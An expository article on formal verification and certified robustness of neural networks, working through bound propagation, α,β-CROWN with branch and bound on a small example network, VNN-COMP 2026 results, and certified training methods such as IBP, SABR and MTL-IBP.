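# Certified Robustness and Formal Verification of Neural Networks and Code-Generating Models

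## What a guarantee about a neural network says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to computer chips and conventional software for decades. Neural networks are harder to verify because nobody writes down the rules they follow, and their numerical parameters are set by training on examples. Certified robustness, the most studied kind of guarantee for networks, is a proof that small changes to an input cannot change the network's decision. Now that language models write software, researchers also look for proofs about those models and the programs they produce.

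### Adversarial examples

Interest in robustness goes back to a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a faint pattern of pixel changes for each. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a human eye, but AlexNet labelled every altered picture in the published examples an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

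The researchers found the patterns by optimisation. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network assign the wrong label to x + r while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to balance keeping r small against reducing the network's error with respect to the wrong label. They called the resulting images adversarial examples.

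Testing with random noise rarely, if ever, finds such inputs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as 28 × 28 grey images, Szegedy and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. Tailored changes with an average size of 0.065 made it misclassify every digit, while larger random noise, of size 0.1, left its error rate at 0%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, share this weakness with deep networks. Research on it continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines it in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters.

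### Local robustness and certified accuracy

A neural network is a function that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and usually passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation in verification work is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that it is a single linear formula as long as no ReLU switches between passing its input through and outputting zero.

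A classifier is a network with one output score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Many classifiers convert the scores to probabilities at the end, but this keeps the scores in the same order, so a proof can work with the raw scores. The margin is the score of the true label minus the highest score among the other labels, so a negative margin means the answer is wrong. If the true label "dog" scores 4.1 and the next highest label, "zebra", scores 3.8, the margin is 0.3.

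Whether a change counts as "small" depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening one pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 by either measure. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 still gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, but the ℓ2 distance is 2.8. A radius therefore means little unless the distance is specified.

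Now take an input x with true label t, write sⱼ(x) for the score of label j, and fix a perturbation radius ε. The classifier is locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and every label j ≠ t: sₜ(x′) > sⱼ(x′).

The guarantee means that the margin stays positive throughout the region. The region contains too many inputs to check one by one. If each pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit can go up one grey level, go down one or stay the same, there are 3 to the power 784 variants, a number with 375 digits. A verifier therefore has to reason about the region as a whole. It doesn't have to find the exact minimum of the margin, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that any guaranteed lower bound above zero is enough.

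The property is local because it concerns one x. Global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label. No useful image classifier can satisfy this definition as stated, because if a picture of a dog is changed into a picture of a zebra in steps smaller than ε, the label must change at some step. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes one repair, which lets the classifier abstain so that a region with no answer separates the labels. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats global robustness as an example of a relational specification, meaning one that compares several runs of a network. Most verification work still targets local robustness.

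Cullen and colleagues also point out that the true label t in the formula above is known for test data but not in live use. A certificate computed in live use guarantees only that the predicted label stays constant near the input, and that label may be wrong. The input may even be an adversarial example already, with a valid certificate for its false label. They conclude that certificates may amount to "security theater". This is a fair warning to someone deploying a classifier, but it doesn't affect measurements on labelled test data that count correctness as well as stability.

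Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated radius. A classifier that always answers "dog" is robust at every radius, but with ten equally common labels its certified accuracy is only 10%. Now suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. At the chosen radius, a verifier proves 600 of those 900 robust, an attack finds label-changing inputs near another 200, and 100 remain undecided. Certified accuracy is 60%. The true share of images that are both correct and robust is between 60% and 70%, and only more computation or a better method can narrow that range.

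### The Hoare triple

The robustness formula has a form that computer scientists had long used for ordinary programs. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, where Q is a program, P is an assertion about its variables called the precondition, and R is the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true before Q starts, R is true when Q finishes. Most later authors write it as {P} Q {R}.

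His example was a program that divides x by y using only subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then keeps subtracting y from r and adding 1 to q until r is smaller than y. The postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y × q. The proof shows that x = r + y × q is true before the loop begins and that each pass through the loop preserves it, so it is true at the end however many passes there were. This argument covers all nonnegative integers at once. If y = 0, the program never stops, but the triple still holds because it applies only to runs that finish. This exception doesn't arise for a feed-forward network, which always finishes because it computes each layer once, in order.

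Local robustness in this form reads:

{ ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε } r ← f(x′) { the highest score in r belongs to t }

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, builds his whole specification language on such triples. Other works use different notation for nearly the same content. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair of predicates, one on the input and one on the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, recast the field's open problems as programming language problems.

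Treating a neural network as a program also suggests how to prove properties of it. Albarghouthi traces the usual method to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing showed that a factorial routine was correct by proving a lemma for each instruction and then combining the lemmas. Abstract interpretation follows the same plan for a network, passing sets of possible values through one layer at a time.

Specifications for neural networks differ from those for ordinary programs in the postcondition. The postcondition of a division program can state everything the program should achieve, but nobody can write a formula for "this picture contains a cat", which is why people train a network to do the task. Albarghouthi calls full functional correctness an unrealistic goal for deep learning. Verification is therefore limited to partial requirements, for example that a classifier is stable under a small change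 in brightness, or that a robot controller never chooses "right" when there is an obstacle on the right. Somebody has to choose these requirements, and Albarghouthi is among those who think writing the specification is harder than proving that it holds.

### Verifiers and their verdicts

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network satisfies a specification. It can return "proved," "violated," or "unknown." A "violated" verdict should come with a counterexample, an allowed input on which the postcondition fails. In a small example from Albarghouthi, the program adds 1 to x, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The input x = 0.1 yields 1.1, so the property is false.

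A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation because every ReLU can be on or off, and the number of combinations can double with each additional unit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports practical difficulties for networks of more than a few million neurons. Many verifiers therefore begin with a fast incomplete method, which may fail to prove a true property. They then reach completeness by splitting the undecided cases, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes.

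A verdict of "violated" is much easier to check than one of "proved". Checking a counterexample means confirming that the input is allowed, running the network on it and looking at the output. A "proved" verdict covers infinitely many inputs, so no single run can confirm it. The rules of VNN-COMP, a yearly contest between verifiers that began in 2020, reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

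An attack searches for counterexamples to a property. Finding one disproves the property, but if the attack finds none, the property may be true or the search may have been poor. Poor searches have made defences look robust when they were not. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences at one leading conference relied on masking the gradients that attacks follow, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how attacks adapted to each defence later broke thirteen more. Hoare had already described programmers who try a reasonable variety of cases and then believe that the program always works.

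Much of the proving relies on two kinds of software, SMT solvers and proof assistants. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. It can be used to search for an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. If the solver finishes, it either finds such a counterexample or proves that none exists. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, a person or a model writes out a proof, and a small trusted core called the kernel checks every step.

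### Three objects of proof

"Verified" can describe a network, a code model or a program, and the guarantee is different for each. A guarantee about a network usually concerns its outputs over a region of numerical inputs. Examples are local robustness and a bound on a controller's steering commands. The proof covers only the specific weights and input region that were checked, so a retrained network needs a new proof.

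A code model is a neural network that classifies or generates program text. A guarantee about a code model is often that its answer stays the same under certain edits to the input. In Albarghouthi's example, an attacker adds code to malware without changing its behaviour, and a malware detector should still flag it. Program text can't be changed by small numerical amounts as pixels can, so a set of permitted edits replaces the ε-region. Ideally, these edits would produce every similar-looking program with the same behaviour, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. A workable specification therefore lists edits known to preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable.

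When a model writes a program, one can also prove properties of the program itself. The triple is then Hoare's original one, with the generated code between the precondition and the postcondition. The proof is the same whether a model or a person wrote the code. Full functional correctness becomes a feasible goal again, because a task such as sorting, unlike an image class such as "cat", has an exact definition.

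A proof about one of these objects does not carry over to another. A code model can give the same wrong answer under every permitted renaming. A proof that one generated sorting routine is correct does not show what the same model would write if the request were worded differently. A robustness certificate for a malware detector does not show that the programs it lets through are correct.

### A small example network

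A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the methods differ. Let x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2.

The question is whether y ≤ 2.5 for every allowed input. As a triple:

{ −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 } y ← ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) { y ≤ 2.5 }

It is easy to test a few points. At x1 = 1, x2 = 1, the hidden values are 2 and 0, so y = 2. At x1 = 0.5, x2 = −0.5, they are 0 and 1, so y = 1. At x1 = −1, x2 = 0.3, both hidden values are 0. None of these points is a counterexample, but the square of allowed inputs contains infinitely many others.

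## α,β-CROWN: bounding outputs and splitting cases

A verifier can settle the question for the whole square at once by computing with sets of values instead of single points. α,β-CROWN, which has won VNN-COMP several times, most recently in 2026, first bounds the network's output this way, then splits the problem into cases if the bound is too loose.

### Sets that contain every possible value

In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general method for proving properties of programs without running them. At each point in the program, an analyser built on this method keeps a set for each variable that contains every value the variable could have there. Suppose i lies between 0 and 9. After the program adds 1 to i, it lies between 1 and 10, so reading entry i of a 20-entry table can't go past the end. The set may include values that never occur, for example if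 i is always even. These extra values make the analysis less precise, but it is still sound because anything true of every value in the set is also true of the values that do occur.

Ordinary programs are hard to analyse this way in large part because they have loops, which feed-forward networks don't. Researchers at ETH Zurich applied the method to neural networks in 2018 with a system called AI2, and in 2019 with a more precise successor, DeepPoly.

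The simplest kind of set to use in such an analysis is an interval. On the small network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. Since this upper bound is more than 2.5, the verdict is "unknown".

The final addition loses precision. h1 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, while h2 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. The interval for h1 contains no information about x2, so the addition combines two extremes that can't occur together.

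A zonotope is a set that keeps some of these connections. It expresses every value as a linear formula in shared unknowns, each of which lies between −1 and 1. Here x1 and x2 can serve as the first two unknowns, and their sum and difference are then exact. A ReLU is not linear, so each one adds a new unknown to cover the error:

h1 = ½(x1 + x2) + ½ + ½e1
h2 = ½(x1 − x2) + ½ + ½e2

Adding the two gives y = x1 + 1 + ½e1 + ½e2, which lies between −1 and 3. The x2 terms cancel, and the upper limit drops from 4 to 3. But the lower limit is worse than with intervals, because a zonotope encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines, and here the lower line goes below zero.

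Linear bounds remove that restriction by using two separate formulas for each value, a lower bound and an upper bound, which can have different slopes. DeepPoly and CROWN both use linear bounds.

| Kind of set | What it keeps about each value | Range found for y |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | lowest and highest value | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope | one linear formula plus an error term | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds | a lower and an upper linear formula | 0 to 3 |
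| Exact answer | | 0 to 2 |

### CROWN's backward pass

Let z be the input to a ReLU and h its output, and suppose z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then h = z, and if u ≤ 0, then h = 0, so in both cases a single line describes the ReLU exactly. The case l < 0 < u is called unstable. No single line fits the ReLU there because its graph is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 1.

The lowest line that stays above the graph passes through its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l, so

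h ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The graph bends upward, which keeps it below this line everywhere in between. From below there is a choice, because any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 works:

h ≥ αz.

When z is positive, αz is at most z. When z is negative, αz is at most 0.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which combines such lines across a whole network. It also covers other activation functions and can use quadratic curves instead of lines. CROWN starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, and replaces each value with one of its lines. For an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. The result is a formula in the inputs to that layer's ReLUs. Each of these inputs is itself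 a weighted sum of values from the layer before, so CROWN substitutes that sum, collects terms and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain.

In the small network l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, and the upper line is ½z + 1. Therefore

y = h1 + h2
≤ [½(x1 + x2) + 1] + [½(x1 − x2) + 1]
= x1 + 2
≤ 3.

For a robustness proof the output is the margin and the verifier needs a lower limit, so the two lines trade places. The last formula then has the form a·x + c. Over all inputs within an ℓ∞ distance ε of x₀, its lowest value is

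a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

If this number is above zero, the classifier is robust at x₀. No search over the region is necessary.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier needs these bounds for every hidden ReLU before it can bound the network's output. It computes them by treating each ReLU's input as the output and running the same procedure on the earlier layers. Loose bounds in an early layer therefore loosen the bounds in every later layer.

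The alternative is to give the constraints to a linear programming solver, which finds the maximum or minimum of a linear function under linear constraints. Such solvers are hard to run in parallel, whereas graphics processors handle CROWN's matrix multiplications well. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that this can make CROWN several orders of magnitude faster than these solvers.

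### The adjustable slope α

The bound on y used only upper lines, so the lower slope α did not matter. It does matter for the difference h1 − h2, because h2 now has a negative weight:

h1 − h2 ≤ ½(x1 + x2) + 1 − α(x1 − x2)
= (½ − α)x1 + (½ + α)x2 + 1.

The largest value over the square is |½ − α| + ½ + α + 1, which is 3 when α = 1 and 2 for any α from 0 to ½. The bound of 2 is exact because h1 − h2 equals 2 at x1 = x2 = 1.

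In a real network every unstable ReLU has such a slope, and the best choice for one depends on the others. α-CROWN therefore adjusts them together by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimiser early leaves the bound looser but still sound.

### A limit on bounding neurons one at a time

No choice of α can bring the bound on y below 3, and neither can a stronger solver, as long as the constraints describe each ReLU by its own lines. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, so y = 2. But the upper line allows each of them to output 1.5, so the constraints allow y = 3, which the network cannot produce at this input.

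The constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line enclose a triangle, so this description of a ReLU is called the triangle relaxation. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much existing verifiers lost by solving the relaxed problem only approximately. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve it exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, including some trained to be robust. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between what the faster verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, and the researchers concluded that the whole class of methods faces an inherent barrier.

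The barrier applies to the triangle, but there are tighter ways to describe a single neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives one and reports that a fast algorithm based on it beats the best possible result under the triangle. A tighter description can also help on the small network, because the triangle uses only the range of the sum x1 + x2 and not the limit on each input. Since x1 is at most 1, h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 everywhere on the square. Adding these gives y ≤ 2.

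Better descriptions of neurons can't remove the difficulty altogether, because finding the tightest possible relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem, according to the same paper. A verifier that must give a definite answer therefore needs a way to keep improving a bound that is still too loose.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound provides this by splitting a problem into cases. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and considers the inputs that switch it off separately from those that switch it on. In each case that ReLU is exactly linear, so it no longer contributes error.

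The first split on the small network is on x1 + x2. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2, which is at most 2. That case is settled. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2, and the upper line for h2 gives

y ≤ x1 + x2 + ½(x1 − x2) + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

This is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits the second case again, on x1 − x2. If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2. If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 ≤ 2. The three remaining cases, the leaves of the search tree, cover the whole square, and y ≤ 2 in each, which proves that y ≤ 2.5.

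The order of the splits matters because the number of leaves can double with each unstable ReLU. One widely used rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. A later rule, filtered smart branching, takes the few best candidates from those estimates and tests them by actually computing the bounds. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on one network, this change alone cut the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

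### The multiplier β

Splitting a ReLU also restricts the inputs. The case where a hidden unit is off covers only part of the original region, which may limit other units too. Plain CROWN cannot use this restriction and computes its final bound over the whole region, including inputs outside the case.

The extra ingredient in β-CROWN is easiest to see with a constraint placed directly on an input. Over the square, x1 + x2 can reach 2. Now suppose a case requires x1 ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0 the quantity −βx1 is zero or positive, so adding it can only raise the total:

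x1 + x2 ≤ x1 + x2 − βx1 = (1 − β)x1 + x2 ≤ |1 − β| + 1.

The last step again takes the maximum over the full square, which is easy to compute. With β = 0 the limit is 2, as before. With β = 1 it is 1, the exact answer. With β = 3 it is 3, which is valid but looser than the limit with β = 0. As with α, every permitted value gives a sound limit, so the optimiser only has to search for a good one.

Each β is a Lagrange multiplier. During the backward pass, β-CROWN assigns one to each split ReLU and adds the corresponding term to the formula before substituting the next layer. Wang and colleagues prove that the best α and β give the same bound as a linear programming solver, as long as the ranges l and u of the hidden units stay fixed. β-CROWN can also optimise those ranges at the same time, which the solver-based methods in their comparison do not do, so its bounds can be tighter.

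The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. For example, if a third hidden unit has input x1 + x2 − 1, a case in which h1 is off and this unit is on requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1, but no input satisfies both. The verifier may add to any upper limit both β times −(x1 + x2) and β times (x1 + x2 − 1), which sum to −β. Raising β lowers the limit without bound, which shows that the case is empty. Unlike β-CROWN with splitting, plain CROWN with splitting is not complete, because it could leave such a case open forever.

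Wang and colleagues measured the effect on three networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. On the first network, an older branch-and-bound verifier that solved linear programs on ordinary processors took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN on a graphics processor, with the better splitting rule, took 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%. It examined about 208,000 cases per property, compared with about 1,000 for the older verifier. Bounds that are quick to compute let a verifier work through many more cases, and here that helped more than solving linear programs for each case.

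A verifier can also stop before all cases are settled and report what it has proved so far. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, CROWN alone proved 1.0% of 200 test images both correct and robust. β-CROWN proved 70.5%, taking about 21 seconds per image, and attacks showed that at most 76.5% could be proved. A method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of relaxation that needs more computation but is often tighter, proved 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. How much β-CROWN improves on CROWN depends heavily on the network. For one residual network on CIFAR-10, CROWN already proved 24.1%, and no verifier could have proved more than 24.8%.

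### Cutting planes and clipping

Since 2021 the developers of α,β-CROWN have worked on reducing the number of cases. One technique adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that every real run of the network satisfies but some impossible points do not. For the small network,

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

is a valid cut. If both ReLUs are on, the left side is 2x1, which is at most x1 + 1 because x1 ≤ 1. If only one is on, the left side is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, again at most x1 + 1. If both are off, it is 0. The cut connects two neurons that the triangle relaxation treats separately, and it gives y ≤ 2 without any splitting. GCP-CROWN makes constraints of this kind usable in bound propagation, and BICCOS derives new cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself.

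A newer addition, Clip-and-Verify, cuts away parts of the input region that the verifier has already dealt with. The first bound on the small network was y ≤ x1 + 2. Wherever x1 ≤ ½, this already proves y ≤ 2.5, so only inputs with x1 between ½ and 1 remain. On that smaller region both ReLU inputs lie between −½ and 2, the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and

y ≤ 0.8(x1 + x2) + 0.4 + 0.8(x1 − x2) + 0.4 = 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

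The property is proved without any splits. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers report that clipping cut problem size and running time by more than half on one family of problems, which concern functions used to prove that a controlled system is stable.

### VNN-COMP 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and scale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. The regular track, the main part of the competition, had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

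| Tool | Regular-track score | Instances solved (of 3,373) | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Ladner and colleagues observe that the best tools again combine linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors. Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding assistant, adds several other techniques to this combination. PyRAT relies on zonotopes. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, as SMT solvers do, to record why a combination of splits failed so that the search does not repeat it.

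α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, but the entrants themselves decide what those instances are. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24. This did not always work in the team's favour. Its two lowest scores came on benchmarks of its own, one of which cost it a penalty for an incorrect result.

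SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, gives some idea of how hard the instances are. It tries a standard attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a case. It solved 1,551 instances without a graphics processor, nearly half as many as the winner. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982, so the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proving properties.

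The total also depends on one large group of easy problems. The safeNLP benchmark, about classifying sentences that a language model has already turned into lists of 30 numbers, supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances. Its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. The results for α,β-CROWN vary a good deal with the kind of network and the number of inputs:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
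|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence vectors) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
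| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu networks recommend turns that keep an aircraft from colliding with another. When researchers published the first proofs about these networks in 2017, individual proofs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The vision transformers are image classifiers built on attention, the mechanism behind current language models, and are very small by current standards. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the radius is a single grey level, ε = 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances unsolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the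 designers had removed nearly all images on which an attack succeeds, so the benchmark had little chance of exposing a false proof.

Traffic-sign networks whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to −1 and 1 were even harder. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any of them.

VGG-16 has the most parameters of any entry, 138 million, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide up the input region directly. The 18 VGG-16 specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, many ReLUs may stay on the same side of zero throughout the region, and those need neither a relaxation nor a split. α,β-CROWN solved all 18, which shows that it can process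 a network of this size. However, the benchmark's description does not state the radius of the perturbations, so the result does not show how much change to a photograph the network can withstand.

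## Image classifiers trained so that proofs succeed

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN works on a network whose weights are already fixed, while certified training adjusts the weights during training so that the network's outputs are easy to bound. This makes the network much easier to verify, but it also makes more mistakes on unaltered images than networks trained in the usual way.

### Robust networks that are hard to certify

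Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier resist attacks. For each training image, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the ε-region for a change that increases the network's error. It repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the error fastest and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly.

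*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trained a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 this way. The network kept the correct label on 72.41% of the test images under a strong collection of attacks at ε = 2/255. With 1,000 seconds for each image, α,β-CROWN then certified none of the first ten. Judging by the attack results, about seven of the ten were probably robust.

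Proofs are difficult when a network has many unstable ReLUs, which can be either on or off within the region. They loosen the bounds, and splitting 50 of them can produce 2⁵⁰ cases. Adversarial training does little to reduce their number because it uses individual inputs rather than whole regions.

Certified training can reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, according to *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026). One experiment tested a network on 200 CIFAR-10 images after training it with CROWN-IBP, a method that mixes interval and linear bounds. At ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved that the network's classifications were correct and robust for 39.5% of the images. An attack changed the classification of all the remaining images that the network had classified correctly, so none were left undecided. However, the network's standard accuracy, the share of unaltered images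 it classifies correctly, was only 54%.

### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues introduced interval bound propagation (IBP) training in 2018. It computes intervals for the whole region around each training image, then calculates the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) from the worst output scores those intervals allow.

Write c for the centres of the intervals entering a layer and r for their half-widths. At the input, c = x and every half-width is ε. A layer with weight matrix W and constants b produces

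c′ = Wc + b
r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval, c′ − r′ and c′ + r′, gives the intervals for the next layer.

At the output, each score sⱼ has a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ. The smallest margin over label j that the intervals allow is mⱼ = lₜ − uⱼ, where t is the true label. The interval loss is

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ)), summed over all labels j ≠ t.

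This is the usual cross-entropy loss with worst-case margins in place of actual ones. If "dog" and "zebra" are the only labels, with the earlier scores of 4.1 and 3.8, the actual margin is 0.3 and the ordinary loss is 0.55. If the intervals allow "dog" to fall to 3.0 and "zebra" to rise to 4.7, the worst margin is −1.7 and the interval loss is 1.87. No input in the region can have a loss higher than 1.87. Training can reduce the interval loss by raising the score for "dog" or by narrowing the intervals. Once every mⱼ is positive, the intervals alone prove the image robust.

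Training on the full region from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε to its final value over hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. During this period they also moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the interval loss:

κ · L(x) + (1 − κ) · L_IBP, with κ falling from 1 to 0.

The formula for r′ shows that narrow intervals require small weights or ReLUs that stay off throughout the region. Both restrict what the network can compute, which lowers its accuracy.

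### Small boxes and weighted losses

Two later methods relax this pressure. SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, first runs an attack to find a damaging input. It then places a box of half-width τ, smaller than ε, around that input, shifting the box if necessary to fit inside the region. The interval loss covers only this small box, so the intervals start and stay narrower.

A loss computed this way can miss the worst input, which may lie elsewhere in the region. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because the loss is used only to find good weights and the verifier checks the full region after training.

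MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues in 2024, keeps the full region but gives it less influence:

L = λ · L_IBP + (1 − λ) · L_adv,

where L_adv is the loss on the input found by an attack. L_adv can be lower than the true worst-case loss but never higher, while L_IBP can be higher but never lower. The weight λ therefore sets a balance between an underestimate and an overestimate.

Good values of λ can be small. Melis and colleagues varied the corresponding weight in their method, AD-CERT, between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 colour photographs in 200 classes. As they reduced it, standard accuracy and resistance to attacks rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. A small amount of interval loss was enough to keep the network verifiable, and adding more mainly reduced accuracy.

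AD-CERT replaces L_adv with a term that trains the new network to produce the same label probabilities on the attacked image as an adversarially trained "teacher" produces on the clean image. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the teacher was the network on which α,β-CROWN had proved none of the first ten images. The new network, which has the same architecture, reached 65.08% certified accuracy. Its standard accuracy was 79.21%, compared with the teacher's 88.67%. At ε = 8/255, standard accuracy fell further, from the teacher's 73.55% to 53.69%.

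### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training can replace intervals with the tighter bounds that verifiers use. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared the different bounds on one MNIST network at ε = 0.3. They scored the tightness of each kind of bound by how much they could prove with it about an ordinarily trained network over a range of radii. They then trained a new network with each kind.

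| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals combined with zonotopes (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval bounds for hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

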